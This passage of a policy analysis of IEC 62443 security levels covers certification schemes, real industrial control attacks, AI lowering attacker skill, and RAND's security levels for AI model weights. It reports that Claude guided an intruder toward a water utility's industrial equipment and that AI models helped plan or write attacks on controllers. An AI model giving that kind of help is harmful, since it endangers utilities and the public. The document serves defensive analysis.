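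A more serious difficulty is that an owner can't tell from a consequence rating which defences are enough. Knowing that an attack could kill two people doesn't help the owner choose between a second login factor and a hardware key store. The owner also has to know how somebody could cause the deaths, for instance with a stolen password or a stolen controller. A rule that severity A means SL4 doesn't solve this, because the committee assigned functions to SL4 with a certain attacker in mind. An owner who followed the rule would be relying on the attacker classes without examining them.

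Such a rule would also be expensive. The control room, the controllers and the safety system can all contribute to a gas release, so under a strict reading all three would be rated SL4. Waterfall calls rating every network SL4 "extraordinarily expensive" and recommends engineering controls to reduce the burden.

The premise is also only partly right, because different attackers can cause different accidents, even though a given accident does the same damage whoever causes it. Criminals using ransomware they bought will probably halt production at the bleach plant. An attacker would have to understand the process and defeat the safety system to fill the building with gas.

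Methods that start from consequences also consider the attacker. Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, assumes that anyone who targets a critical system will succeed in sabotaging it. Its users rank the possible consequences, map the systems involved, work out how an attacker would reach them, and then choose protections.

Caudle is right that a zone where an attack could kill people shouldn't get a low target just because an attack seems unlikely. The owner should use consequence to set a minimum target for such zones and to decide where to look first. Choosing between defences still requires a description of the attacker, unless a physical change removes the consequence, as the bleach plant's small chlorine vessel does. Such a change works against every attacker who comes in over the network, and the controllers' target can then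 fall to the level that a spoiled batch justifies.

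## 2010s to 2026: how products and plants are assessed

The owner of a bleach plant who wants SL3 controllers can either take a supplier's word that a model qualifies or ask for a certificate from an independent laboratory. The laboratory reviews how the supplier develops its products, checks the required functions and scans for known flaws. It doesn't attack the product with the means and resources that the definition of SL3 gives an attacker. Since 2026, running plants can also be certified under a separate scheme, but the result depends on target levels that the owner sets.

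### What the laboratory does

ISASecure runs five certification schemes, four for suppliers and one for asset owners. Its scheme for components requires four kinds of evidence (ISASecure, 2019).

| Evidence | What the laboratory looks for | Does the level matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Process certificate | A documented development process that complies with part 4-1, and signs that staff follow it | No |
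| Development records | Proof that the supplier applied the process to this product | Only for the risk that known flaws may leave |
| Function checks | Every function that part 4-2 requires for this type of product | Yes |
| Vulnerability scan | Flaws that are already public | Only for the risk that known flaws may leave |

Suppose a supplier seeks security level 3 (SL3) for a chlorine controller. The laboratory reads the controller's threat model, which describes possible attacks on it, and the supplier's own test results. It compares the controller's functions with those required for SL3 and then scans the device.

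Some functions need an independent test. ISASecure's *Baseline document versions and errata for CSA 1.0.0 specifications* (2025) makes the assessor responsible for choosing a suitable test and watching it run, though the assessor may use the supplier's tools and staff. For example, an assessor could check the second login factor by entering only a password and seeing whether the controller denies access.

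A certified product may still have known security issues if the remaining risk is below a limit, which varies with the security level. Only this limit and the function list differ between a level 1 and a level 4 certificate.

Laboratories also used to test robustness by sending a device malformed or excessive network traffic to see whether it kept working. ISASecure dropped this test from the component scheme in 2019, when it extended the scheme from embedded devices to all types of component. Suppliers still have to test their own products under part 4-1, and the laboratory reviews the records.

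Part 4-1 also includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. This comes closest to imitating an attacker. But the process certificate has no levels, so the scheme doesn't require more skilled testers for SL3 or a larger budget for SL4.

The certificate is valid only while the supplier maintains the product. For example, Rockwell Automation (2024) publishes a certificate for a Cisco network switch that Rockwell sells under its own name. It confirms that the switch meets security level 2, and it remains valid while Cisco keeps its process certificate and maintains that version of the switch under the certified process.

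If a serious flaw turns up after certification and the supplier decides that an update can't fix it, the supplier must tell the laboratory, which must then withdraw the certificate within 90 days. Advising customers to install a firewall doesn't count as a fix, since the flaw is still in the product. The rule is sensible, but it relies on suppliers to report a decision that will lead to the loss of their certificate.

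### The evaluation methods in parts 6-1 and 6-2

The series now includes two assessment methods, but for years certifiers had to work out their own. One of the two, Part 6-1, which IEC published in March 2024, covers firms that install and maintain control systems. Its table of criteria and sample evidence fills nearly 120 pages, but firms can also use other evidence to show that they meet the criteria.

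IEC (2025) published Part 6-2, which covers components, in January of that year. The evaluator first examines the environment the supplier assumes for the product, the threat model and the choice of requirements, then the design documents, user instructions and test results. For each requirement, the supplier has to state whether the component meets it alone or only with support from the surrounding system. The product can't pass if any step is inconclusive.

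The method distinguishes between "check", which means making a simple comparison, and "examine", which requires expert judgement. IEC asks evaluators only to "check" that a threat model exists and has the content required by part 4-1. They don't have to judge whether it includes an attacker like the one in the definition of the requested level. The threat model would have been a good place to connect the product with that attacker, because it is where a supplier describes the attackers and other threats it is concerned about.

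Part 6-2 does not prescribe tools for vulnerability or penetration testing. It also lets suppliers and asset owners act as evaluators, so a part 6-2 evaluation cited in a brochure may be the supplier's assessment of its own product. A buyer who wants an outside opinion needs to ask who carried out the evaluation.

### Most certificates are for level 1

ISASecure publishes a register of certified components, which had 97 entries after its latest addition in August 2026.

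| Scheme | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scheme, for embedded devices | 32 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Current scheme, for all components | 34 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 55 |
| Both | 66 | 26 | 5 | 0 | 97 |

About two thirds of the entries are for level 1. The five level 3 entries cover four products, because a power controller from GE Power Conversion appears in two versions. The others are a controller from Saia-Burgess, a remote terminal unit from Bitron and a rail security platform from Cervello.

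Level 3 certificates are also fairly new. *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*, an undated article from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that nobody had certified a device above level 2. The oldest level 3 entry now in the register dates from 31 December 2023.

These figures count product versions, so Honeywell's C300 controller accounts for eight entries in the register. One entry seems to be a duplicate. The older scheme had only three levels until 2018, when ISASecure aligned it with part 4-2. Other certification bodies also issue IEC 62443 certificates, and the products they certify may be distributed differently across the levels.

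A product with a level 1 certificate can also be fairly strong, because the certificate shows only the level of its weakest heading. A controller that meets every SL3 requirement except those for confidentiality, where it reaches only SL1, gets a level 1 certificate. It might still suit the bleach plant, whose target for confidentiality is 1, but the owner would have to ask the supplier for the results under each heading to find out.

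The absence of level 4 certificates is harder to explain. By ISASecure's count, part 4-2 has 116 requirements up to SL3 and 122 up to SL4, so a supplier that has reached SL3 needs at most six more functions to reach SL4. Low demand is probably at least as important a reason as technical difficulty.

### The case for SL2 as a minimum

ISASecure's 2024 paper recommends SL2 as a minimum because SL1 doesn't address intentional attacks. To support this, it describes what an attacker could do with a component that has only the SL1 functions.

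Such a component doesn't have to prove its identity to the rest of the system, so an attacker's device can pose as a controller. It may leave a remote session open long after the technician has finished using it. The connectors used to test the circuit board in the factory may still work, and anyone who handles the device on its way to the plant can plug into them.

A firewall can compensate for some of these gaps, but ISASecure says that some protections need support from both the control system and its devices. For example, a control system can authenticate a device only if both support the same method. The owner may therefore have to make an exception for a single old controller in an otherwise well-protected zone.

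Following the recommendation adds cost, since Part 4-2 has 50 requirements at SL1 and 93 at SL2. No single product needs all of them, because the count includes separate versions for devices, network equipment and software. The extra functions may cost more than they are worth for a simple sensor wired directly to a controller with no network connection, but ISASecure's case is strong for anything on a network. Its members include certification bodies, which gain from stricter requirements, but also the suppliers and plant owners who would pay for them.

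The paper came out in February 2024, and most register entries since then have still been for level 1 (25 of the 38 dated between March 2024 and August 2026). Of the five entries from 2026, one is for level 1, three are for level 2 and one is for level 3, but five are too few to establish a trend.

ISASecure has dropped SL1 for industrial devices that connect to the internet. ISA's *Building a Resilient World* explains that the basic tier of its certification for these devices starts a little above SL2 because certifiers were more concerned about intentional and often sophisticated attacks. The advanced tier is meant to resist the SL4 attacker.

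### What the NSA found missing

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets security rules for national security systems, the government systems that handle military, intelligence and similarly sensitive work. An April 2024 directive requires control systems in this category to meet at least NIST's "moderate" baseline of 470 security measures. NSA's *Operational Technology Assurance Partnership* (2025) examines whether a controller that meets part 4-2 can support those measures.

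The agency looked at "smart" controllers, which have more computing power and network functions than ordinary ones. It judged 154 of the 470 measures relevant to such a device and compared them with the requirements of part 4-2 up to SL3. It found 74 of these requirements relevant, but they didn't adequately cover 13 of the NIST measures. To close the gaps, the NSA wrote one new requirement and five enhancements:

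- **Wireless:** users can physically switch off any wireless connection, and it is off by default.
- **Network name:** a controller that acts as a wireless access point doesn't broadcast its name by default.
- **Locked screens:** a locked display can hide what was on it, except for information that operators need for safety.
- **Removable media:** the controller can block unauthorised USB sticks, laptops and similar devices.
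- **Encryption:** the controller can encrypt stored data and everything it sends over its active external connections.
- **Approved methods:** the encryption uses methods that the NSA has approved.

All six additions concern use control or data confidentiality. The NSA found no gaps under the other five foundational requirements, which is a fairly good result for part 4-2. The NSA's additions on encryption are probably the most useful, because they specify a method where the supplier had some freedom to choose. Hiding a network's name is much less useful, because it keeps the network out of a casual search, but anyone with common radio software can still find it once devices start communicating.

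The NSA compared one list of functions with another, so the result can't show whether a controller with all 80 functions would stop the SL3 attacker. The agency names nation states among the likely adversaries of these systems but didn't include the SL4 requirements in its analysis, so it evidently doesn't assume that defending against a nation state always requires SL4.

The same report gives a reason to doubt that more functions are what controllers need most. The NSA reviewed flaws from 2023 and 2024 in eight manufacturers' products. The most common, with 11 cases, was the buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and overwrites other parts of its memory. Memory corruption and poor checking of input followed with 10 cases each. None of the six additions would prevent these flaws, which are mostly programming mistakes, but better development and testing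 might.

ISA (2026) announced on 20 August that ISASecure and the NSA would develop High Criticality Component Security Assurance (HCSA), a scheme based on the existing one for components. Once the scheme is complete and the NSA has accepted it, an HCSA certificate will count as evidence when the agency decides whether to add a product to its list for national security systems. ISA refers to the NSA's six additions but gives no security level for the new scheme. It invited manufacturers to help develop HCSA.

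### Certified devices with basic flaws

In June 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of 56 vulnerabilities in control equipment from ten manufacturers. Many came from design decisions, such as letting anyone on the network send commands to a device without logging in. Seventy-four percent of the affected product families had some form of security certification.

Jos Wetzels, Daniel dos Santos and Mohammad Ghafari examined 45 product families in active use for a follow-up paper, *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023), and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every one.

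The 74% figure includes several kinds of certificate, not just those for IEC 62443, and Forescout had no comparison group. If 90% of all such products were certified, the figure would mean that certified products were doing better than the rest. The studies show that a certified product can still have a basic flaw, but they don't show that certification is useless.

This is unsurprising given how laboratories work. The scan finds only published flaws, and a function check can confirm that a controller's web page requires a password even though an attacker can use an older maintenance protocol that doesn't.

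In December 2022, six months after Forescout's study, ISASecure added the rule on withdrawing certificates for unfixed flaws and made assessors fully responsible for independent tests. Its record of changes doesn't mention the study, so the timing may be a coincidence. Both changes help, but neither requires the laboratory to search for unknown flaws.

Researchers could test how much a certificate is worth by having the same testers try to break into certified and uncertified controllers of similar age and purpose, without telling them which were certified. If both groups took about as long to break into, owners would have little reason to pay extra for the certificate.

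### The Cyber Resilience Act

European law will soon require manufacturers to show that their products are secure, whether or not their customers ask. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for almost all products with digital elements. Under the act as adopted, manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

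The act has no equivalent of the four security levels. Manufacturers must assess the risks of their product and protect it accordingly. They don't have to use a harmonised standard, but if a product follows one that the European Commission has listed for this purpose, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

CENELEC wants its amended version of part 4-2 to play this role. Until the amendment is finished and listed, a certificate for the current edition can support a manufacturer's case but doesn't bring the legal presumption. Even a finished standard would have to reconcile security levels, which let a buyer ask for SL1 or SL3, with the act, which requires whatever security fits the risk. A supplier couldn't rely on an SL1 certificate if its own risk assessment showed that people were likely to attack the product.

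The act lets manufacturers assess ordinary products themselves and reserves stricter procedures for listed categories. Industrial controllers aren't a listed category, so many won't need an outside assessor. Firewalls are listed, and their manufacturers have to involve a third party. At the bleach plant, the manufacturer of the controllers could therefore sign its own declaration, but the firewall in front of them would get an outside assessment.

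The act is stricter than ISASecure about known flaws. Manufacturers must not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, whereas ISASecure allows some remaining risk and varies the limit by security level.

### Assessing a running plant

Only an assessment of the plant itself reveals faults in how it uses its products, such as the bleach plant's password-only supplier login. ISASecure's *Evaluation planning for the asset owner* (2026) describes a scheme for such assessments, called Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA). It covers control systems that are running or ready to run, along with the staff, the procedures and the outside firms that maintain them.

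An owner can choose an inspection or a certification. Both use the same method, but an inspection produces only a report on a particular date. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. The work has three phases:

1. The assessors determine whether the owner's risk assessment follows part 3-2.
2. They check that the owner and its service providers have written security policies and procedures, which corresponds to maturity level 2.
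3. They check that people follow these procedures and that the plant uses its technical functions properly, which corresponds to maturity level 3.

Assessors read documents, interview staff, inspect settings and sometimes run tests. In a large plant, they may examine a representative sample of zones. They need the owner's approval for any scan or test that could affect the equipment, because network scans have caused some control components to fail. Simulating a real attack would be riskier still. A plant is ineligible if a cloud service can change its process.

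The technical requirements come from part 3-3, and the target level of each zone determines which ones apply. A requirement counts against the owner only if the result is "not met", and one such result is enough to prevent certification. The other results are acceptable:

- The plant meets the requirement.
- The requirement belongs to a higher level than the zone's target.
- The zone doesn't use the technology in question.
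- The owner has documented why the risk doesn't justify the requirement.
- A documented compensating measure is in place.

Suppose the bleach plant applies for a certificate. The controllers have a target of 3 for authentication, so the supplier's engineers need a second login factor. They don't have one, and the plant fails. The owner could fix this by switching on the second factor. It could also revise its risk assessment and lower the target to 2, which doesn't require a second factor, and the plant could then pass with the same login as before.

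The assessors would have some protection against this trick, since they review the risk assessment in the first phase. But the owner chooses the method for setting the target. An assessor can object if the owner ignored its own procedure, but would find it much harder to object if the owner followed it and judged the dismissed engineer to be less dangerous.

Assessors check the requirements one at a time, so the pass rule doesn't require anyone to calculate a zone's achieved level. Two zones with a target of 3 can both pass even if one has all the functions on the SL3 list and the other has several written exceptions. Anyone who relies on the certificate, such as an insurer, should therefore ask to see the target levels and exceptions in the inspection report. The owner decides whether to release the report.

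ACSSA assesses both technical levels and organisational maturity. The technical requirements vary with the target level, but the owner always has to show that its procedures exist and that staff follow them. Part 2-2, on security program ratings, is meant to combine the two measures in one rating for a plant in operation. Combining them makes sense because technical functions lose much of their value without upkeep. An SL3 firewall whose rules nobody has reviewed for five years may protect a zone less well than an SL2 firewall that somebody checks every month. But a combined rating could hide which of the two needs attention, so owners would still have to look at both.

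Against the dismissed engineer, the owner's procedures may matter more than the security level. ISASecure gives deleting accounts when employees leave as an example of a procedure an owner may need. If nobody at the bleach plant deleted the engineer's account, the controllers would accept the old password whatever security level they were certified to. An assessor would find the mistake in a few minutes by comparing the list of accounts with the list of current staff.

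## 2010 to 2026: how recorded attacks compare with the attacker classes

In the definitions of SL2 to SL4, an attacker with more resources also has more motivation and at least as much skill. The developers of Stuxnet, which damaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, fit that pattern, but many later attackers don't. Groups linked to governments have broken into plants by using default passwords, and activists with strong political motives have attacked with very little skill. AI is now also making control system skills easier to obtain, so a target level chosen in 2020 may no longer describe the attackers a plant faces.

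### Five attacks, rated on four properties

The table rates five attacks using the terms in the level definitions. The definitions set no thresholds for these terms, so the ratings are judgements. The ratings are based on what the attackers used, which may be less than what they had.

| Attack | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2010 | Sophisticated | Extended | Control systems | High | SL4 |
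| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Sophisticated | Moderate or extended | Control systems | High | SL3 or SL4 |
| Unitronics controllers, United States, 2023 | Simple | Low | Mostly generic | High | None |
| Wind and solar farms, Poland, 2025 | Mostly simple | Extended | Control systems | High | None |
| Exposed controllers, United States, 2026 | Simple | Moderate | Control systems | High | None |

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor et al., 2025) explains that it travelled on USB drives because the control network had no outside connection. Its developers needed unpublished flaws in Windows and detailed knowledge of the centrifuges, and few organisations other than governments could have obtained both. They fit the SL4 attacker description well, but the list of SL4 functions matches the attack less closely. Most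 of what SL4 adds for components concerns passwords, clocks and logs, which would have been more useful for investigating the attack than for protecting the plant.

Triton reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant, but the plant shut down before anyone was hurt. In 2020 the US Treasury linked the malware to a Russian government research institute. Ehrlich rated the attackers at level 3, but the same matrix gives level 4 if one assumes they had a government's resources, so even an attack whose properties fit the levels well can be rated at two different levels.

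The 2023 attackers, who called themselves CyberAv3ngers, belonged to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They compromised at least 75 Israeli-made Unitronics controllers in the United States, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026). The controllers were reachable from the internet, and the attackers probably got in with default passwords. They replaced the controllers' programs with their own, which takes some knowledge of control systems, but no more than a keen hobbyist could pick up.

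On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms and tried to wipe the computers of a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. Every farm allowed remote logins without a second factor, and many of the damaged devices still had default passwords. At the heating plant, intruders had spent months studying the network and its control systems, although CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the earlier and later intruders were the same people.

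CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group it links to Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them to a different group with moderate confidence.

The last row of the table covers a second Iranian-affiliated campaign, which began no later than March 2026. The attackers used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to misconfigured controllers on the internet. At one victim, they left the ordinary program working but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury also found disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a process could become dangerous without the operators noticing. At the bleach plant, this would mean both loss of view and loss of protection. Getting in took almost no skill, but changing the program this way required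 understanding it.

### Why capable attackers use simple means

Investigators can't judge a group's full abilities from a login with a default password, because the group needed nothing more to get in. Simple methods require few resources and leave little evidence pointing to a particular government. They also let a group save its better tools, which defenders can study once they have been used.

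The power industry has seen both approaches. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes Industroyer, the malware that cut power in Kyiv in December 2016. It opened circuit breakers with valid commands and then attacked the tools engineers needed to restore supply, which took deep knowledge of how grids recover. In March 2019 an attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls of sPower, an American renewable energy company, and interrupted its communications for more than 12 hours. The company could not monitor 500 megawatts of generation during the interruptions, but no generation was lost. The Polish attackers had much the same effect at the farms, with far more preparation and destruction.

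Some of the evidence from Poland suggests that basic protection works even against a group of this kind. Where a control computer had its own administrator password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. At SL1, Part 3-3 already requires a system to support changing default passwords. At the large heating plant, security software recognised and blocked the wiping program.

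Some of the farms' controllers could also check whether new software came from the manufacturer. None of the owners had switched this check on, so the attackers were able to load corrupted software. The check might not have stopped them anyway, because a flaw allowed attackers to bypass it.

The same campaign also shows why basic protection isn't enough. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on a smaller heating plant that serves 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped its steam turbine and water treatment, but the operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. The attackers got in through a private mobile network that connects remote equipment. CERT Polska knew of no earlier real attack that used this route, and investigators took more than three months to find it.

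The standard is right to describe what an attacker can do, not just what attackers usually do, because an owner who plans only for default passwords is unprepared for a group that finds a new way in. But changing default passwords should come before buying SL4 equipment.

### Motivation without skill, and skill without money

In December 2025, the FBI, CISA and NSA report *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* described several groups that reach control equipment through poorly protected remote-screen connections. The agencies consider these attacks less sophisticated and less damaging than those of state groups. The activists may be at least as motivated as an intelligence officer, so they combine SL4 motivation with SL2 skills on the standard's scale.

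Attacks that take little skill can still do harm. Within days of 27 July 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states reported that attackers had changed the network addresses and passwords of internet-facing controllers, which cut operators off from them. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. By early August, reports had come from at least 12 states, though ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to supply.

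These attackers are hard to assign to any level. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* calls the attribution uncertain but notes reports of an Iranian group. Anyone from a teenager to a military unit could have changed those passwords. The damage depended mostly on what the controller did and whether staff could run the pumps by hand. Several victims also had similar networks set up by outside firms, so one method could work at many utilities. These attacks took much less skill than the one on the Polish farms, but they caused flooding, which is a worse result than the farms suffered.

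Skilled insiders with little money are the opposite case. The best-known example, from 2000, predates the standard. A man who had worked for a contractor on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia used a laptop and radio equipment to release large amounts of raw sewage after the local council refused to hire him. He resembled the bleach plant's dismissed engineer.

The four properties tend somewhat to rise together. An attacker with money can hire skilled people, and only someone with a strong motive will spend a year on one plant. But a well-funded attacker can still use simple means, and someone can be strongly motivated by anger without having any money.

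### What a single level does with an uneven attacker

If an assessor who needs a single level uses each attacker's highest-rated property, all five attacks in the table are rated SL4, because all five groups were highly motivated. Stuxnet then gets the same level as an attack that used a default password. Using only the attackers' means puts the last three attacks at SL2, including the one in which the attackers disabled alarms. The German railway guideline leaves motivation out of its calculation, so high motivation alone cannot raise the level.

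Some researchers keep the properties separate. Deloglos, Elks and Tantawy (2020), in *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, treat an attacker as a point in a space with one dimension for each property. Every possible attack is a point in the same space, placed where its typical user would be. The closer an attack lies to the attacker, the more likely the attacker is to choose it. If all properties have equal weight, the steps are:

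d = √(sum of the squared differences between attacker and attack)

s = 1 − d / (sum of all distances)

P = s / (sum of all scores s)

Suppose the dismissed engineer scores 0.9 for skills and 0.1 for resources, on scales from 0 to 1, and can choose from three attacks. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Attack | Skills | Resources | Distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with an old password | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 30% |
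| Reprogram the safety system from a technician's laptop | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47% |
| Exploit an unpublished flaw in the firewall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 23% |

The model sensibly ranks the expensive attack last, but it ranks the old password second, and a real engineer would surely try that first. Deloglos and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker need not prefer a difficult attack when an easy one may work. They therefore place an attack according to the people expected to use it, if possible from records of past attacks. With good records, they would place the old password close to the profile of a dismissed employee.

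The formula also works poorly when there are many attacks to choose from. The scores of *m* attacks always add up to *m* − 1, so no attack can get a probability above 1/(*m* − 1). That limit is 50% for three attacks but only 1% for 101, at which point all the attacks look nearly equally likely. The model first shortens the list by removing attacks that wouldn't work on the chosen device, but the list may still be long for a poorly maintained plant.

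The separate ratings are more useful to a plant owner than the probabilities. An attacker with knowledge but no money is a reason to delete old accounts promptly and require two people for dangerous changes, but chips that withstand laboratory attacks are unnecessary against this attacker. Writing the four ratings next to the target would show this difference between knowledge and money, which "SL3" alone does not show.

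### Evidence that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) is the clearest official statement so far on how AI affects the skill attackers need. It describes unnamed attackers using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens controllers in the United States and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies believe that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" such work takes, but they give no measurement. The scripts relied on known flaws, weak passwords and a public software library, and the agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation. A competent programmer could have written similar scripts without AI, but nobody has published evidence on whether these attackers could have.

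A January 2026 intrusion in Mexico bears more directly on control system skills. An unidentified attacker broke into a water utility in Monterrey during a wider campaign against government bodies. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports Dragos's finding that the attacker relied heavily on AI tools and that Anthropic's model Claude pointed the attacker to the industrial equipment. An attacker breaking into many government offices might otherwise have overlooked it.

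The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The test included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*).

| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos ranked at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
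| Best American model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

These are only plans, and they could fail in a real plant. The models also received information about their targets that an outside attacker would first have to obtain. But Frenos used a fairly simple set-up and expects better tools to raise the scores. It hasn't named the models, so readers can't tell whether the low scores reflect a lack of ability or a refusal to help. Frenos also sells security testing to plant owners, so it benefits when they are worried about attacks.

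In a test with real controllers, Claude made it easier to develop an attack, but significant hurdles remained when no human guided it (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). This suggests that AI, at least for now, does more to speed up specialists than to replace them.

The claim that AI turns beginners into control system attackers is plausible, but it rests on expert opinion and tests of the models themselves. Measuring the effect would require comparing beginners who attack the same test plant with and without a model, and no such trial seems to have been published.

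How soon such help spreads depends partly on models that anyone can download, because no provider can monitor or block their use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the same gap holds for industrial attacks, models as good as Frenos's best three will be free to download around May 2027. That assumption is very uncertain, because Epoch's estimate covers cybersecurity in general.

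By mid-November, public records listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Attackers still ignore nearly 99 in 100 flaws, which is evidence against the idea that AI has made every new flaw dangerous. These figures cover all software, so the increase for industrial equipment may be larger or smaller.

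### Do generic and specific skills still separate two groups?

The step from SL2 to SL3 assumes that people with general hacking skills and people who know control systems are different groups, which was roughly true for years. Security experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that the expertise and effort involved often discouraged hackers from attacking industrial systems at all. This gave SL2 plants some protection that isn't among the listed security functions, so a plant can lose it and still pass every check.

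How difficult an attack remains depends on what the attacker needs to know. Manuals and public software show how a controller communicates, and an AI model can use them to write a working script. Textbooks explain how a chlorine process can go wrong. Details of a particular bleach plant, such as which valve feeds the tank, are not in textbooks but may be in the controllers' project files. The Iranian-affiliated attackers of 2026 copied such files before they changed anything.

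Knowledge of the individual plant therefore probably distinguishes attackers better today than general knowledge of control systems. The dismissed engineer already has that knowledge but may lack ordinary hacking skill, which AI can also supply. A plant should worry about people who know its equipment and can now get help with hacking at least as much as about hackers who learn how such equipment works, though most warnings concern the hackers.

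The public record gives some reason to doubt that control system skills have become common. If they had, more attacks should resemble the one that overrode safe limits, but the largest wave of 2026 consisted of changed passwords and addresses. Attackers may not need anything better while so many controllers are open to the internet, or they may still be preparing harder attacks, as the agencies suspect in the Siemens case. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, says that the barrier used to be expertise and is now time.

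### Targets that are older than their attackers

Industrial controllers commonly stay in service for 15 to 25 years, according to Vardhan and colleagues. A plant that set its targets in 2020 and bought equipment to match may still be running it in 2045.

The definitions will still apply then, because "simple means" and "moderate resources" are relative terms, but what they refer to will have changed. If "simple" means whatever is easy to get, an AI-written script for a Siemens controller is becoming a simple means, and the SL2 functions now have to stop something the committee would once have assigned to SL3. If "simple" keeps its 2013 meaning, the SL2 functions still match their description, but fewer attackers are limited to simple means, so the owner has to raise the target level. On either reading the plant needs more protection, and a reader can't tell this from the "2" in its documents.

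Attackers' motivation changes even faster than their skill, and for reasons unrelated to AI. US agencies link the recent increase in Iranian attacks to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. A small American water utility that considered Iran an unlikely attacker in 2020 may have been right at the time. CERT Polska blames the attacks in Poland on a group also known as Dragonfly. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues describe how Dragonfly gained access to American and European energy systems between 2015 and 2017 but caused no disruption. If CERT Polska is right, a group that had the skills to destroy equipment but held back for years has now begun to do so.

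Old security-level targets are still not the most urgent problem. The American controllers in the 2023 and 2026 attacks were open to the internet, and many of the Polish devices had default passwords. A plant that set a modest target of SL2 in 2020 and met it would have kept out most of these attackers. Alspach's experts add that AI gives defenders new ways to protect equipment that used to be hard to secure.

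The bleach plant's owner can revise a target in an afternoon but can't add a security chip to an installed controller. It therefore makes sense to buy controllers with a higher capability level than the current target requires, and to leave the extra functions off until a reassessment shows they are needed. If no such controller is available, the owner will have to rely on firewalls and other compensating countermeasures, which are easier to replace every few years.

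## 2024 to 2026: attacker-based security levels for AI model weights

In May 2024 RAND published a scale of five security levels for AI models. Like IEC 62443, it defines each level by the attacker a system should resist, but it also specifies the attacker's headcount, deadline and budget. The scale covers only the theft of model weights. Others have since extended it to tampering and the theft of research ideas, and one group is turning the scale's highest level into a detailed standard.

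### Why the weights are worth stealing

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model works. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights pays none of this. Running the model then costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights.

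A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy in someone else's data centre, and it can't get the copy back. RAND cites press reports of two irreversible leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and considers at least one of the two to have been a leading model when it leaked.

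RAND chose the weights over other secrets partly because they are easier to defend. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public websites. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the file. The levels don't cover sabotage of a model, misuse through its ordinary interface, or models whose weights the developer publishes.

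### Five operational capacities

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each defined by an upper limit on the resources an attacker can commit to one operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
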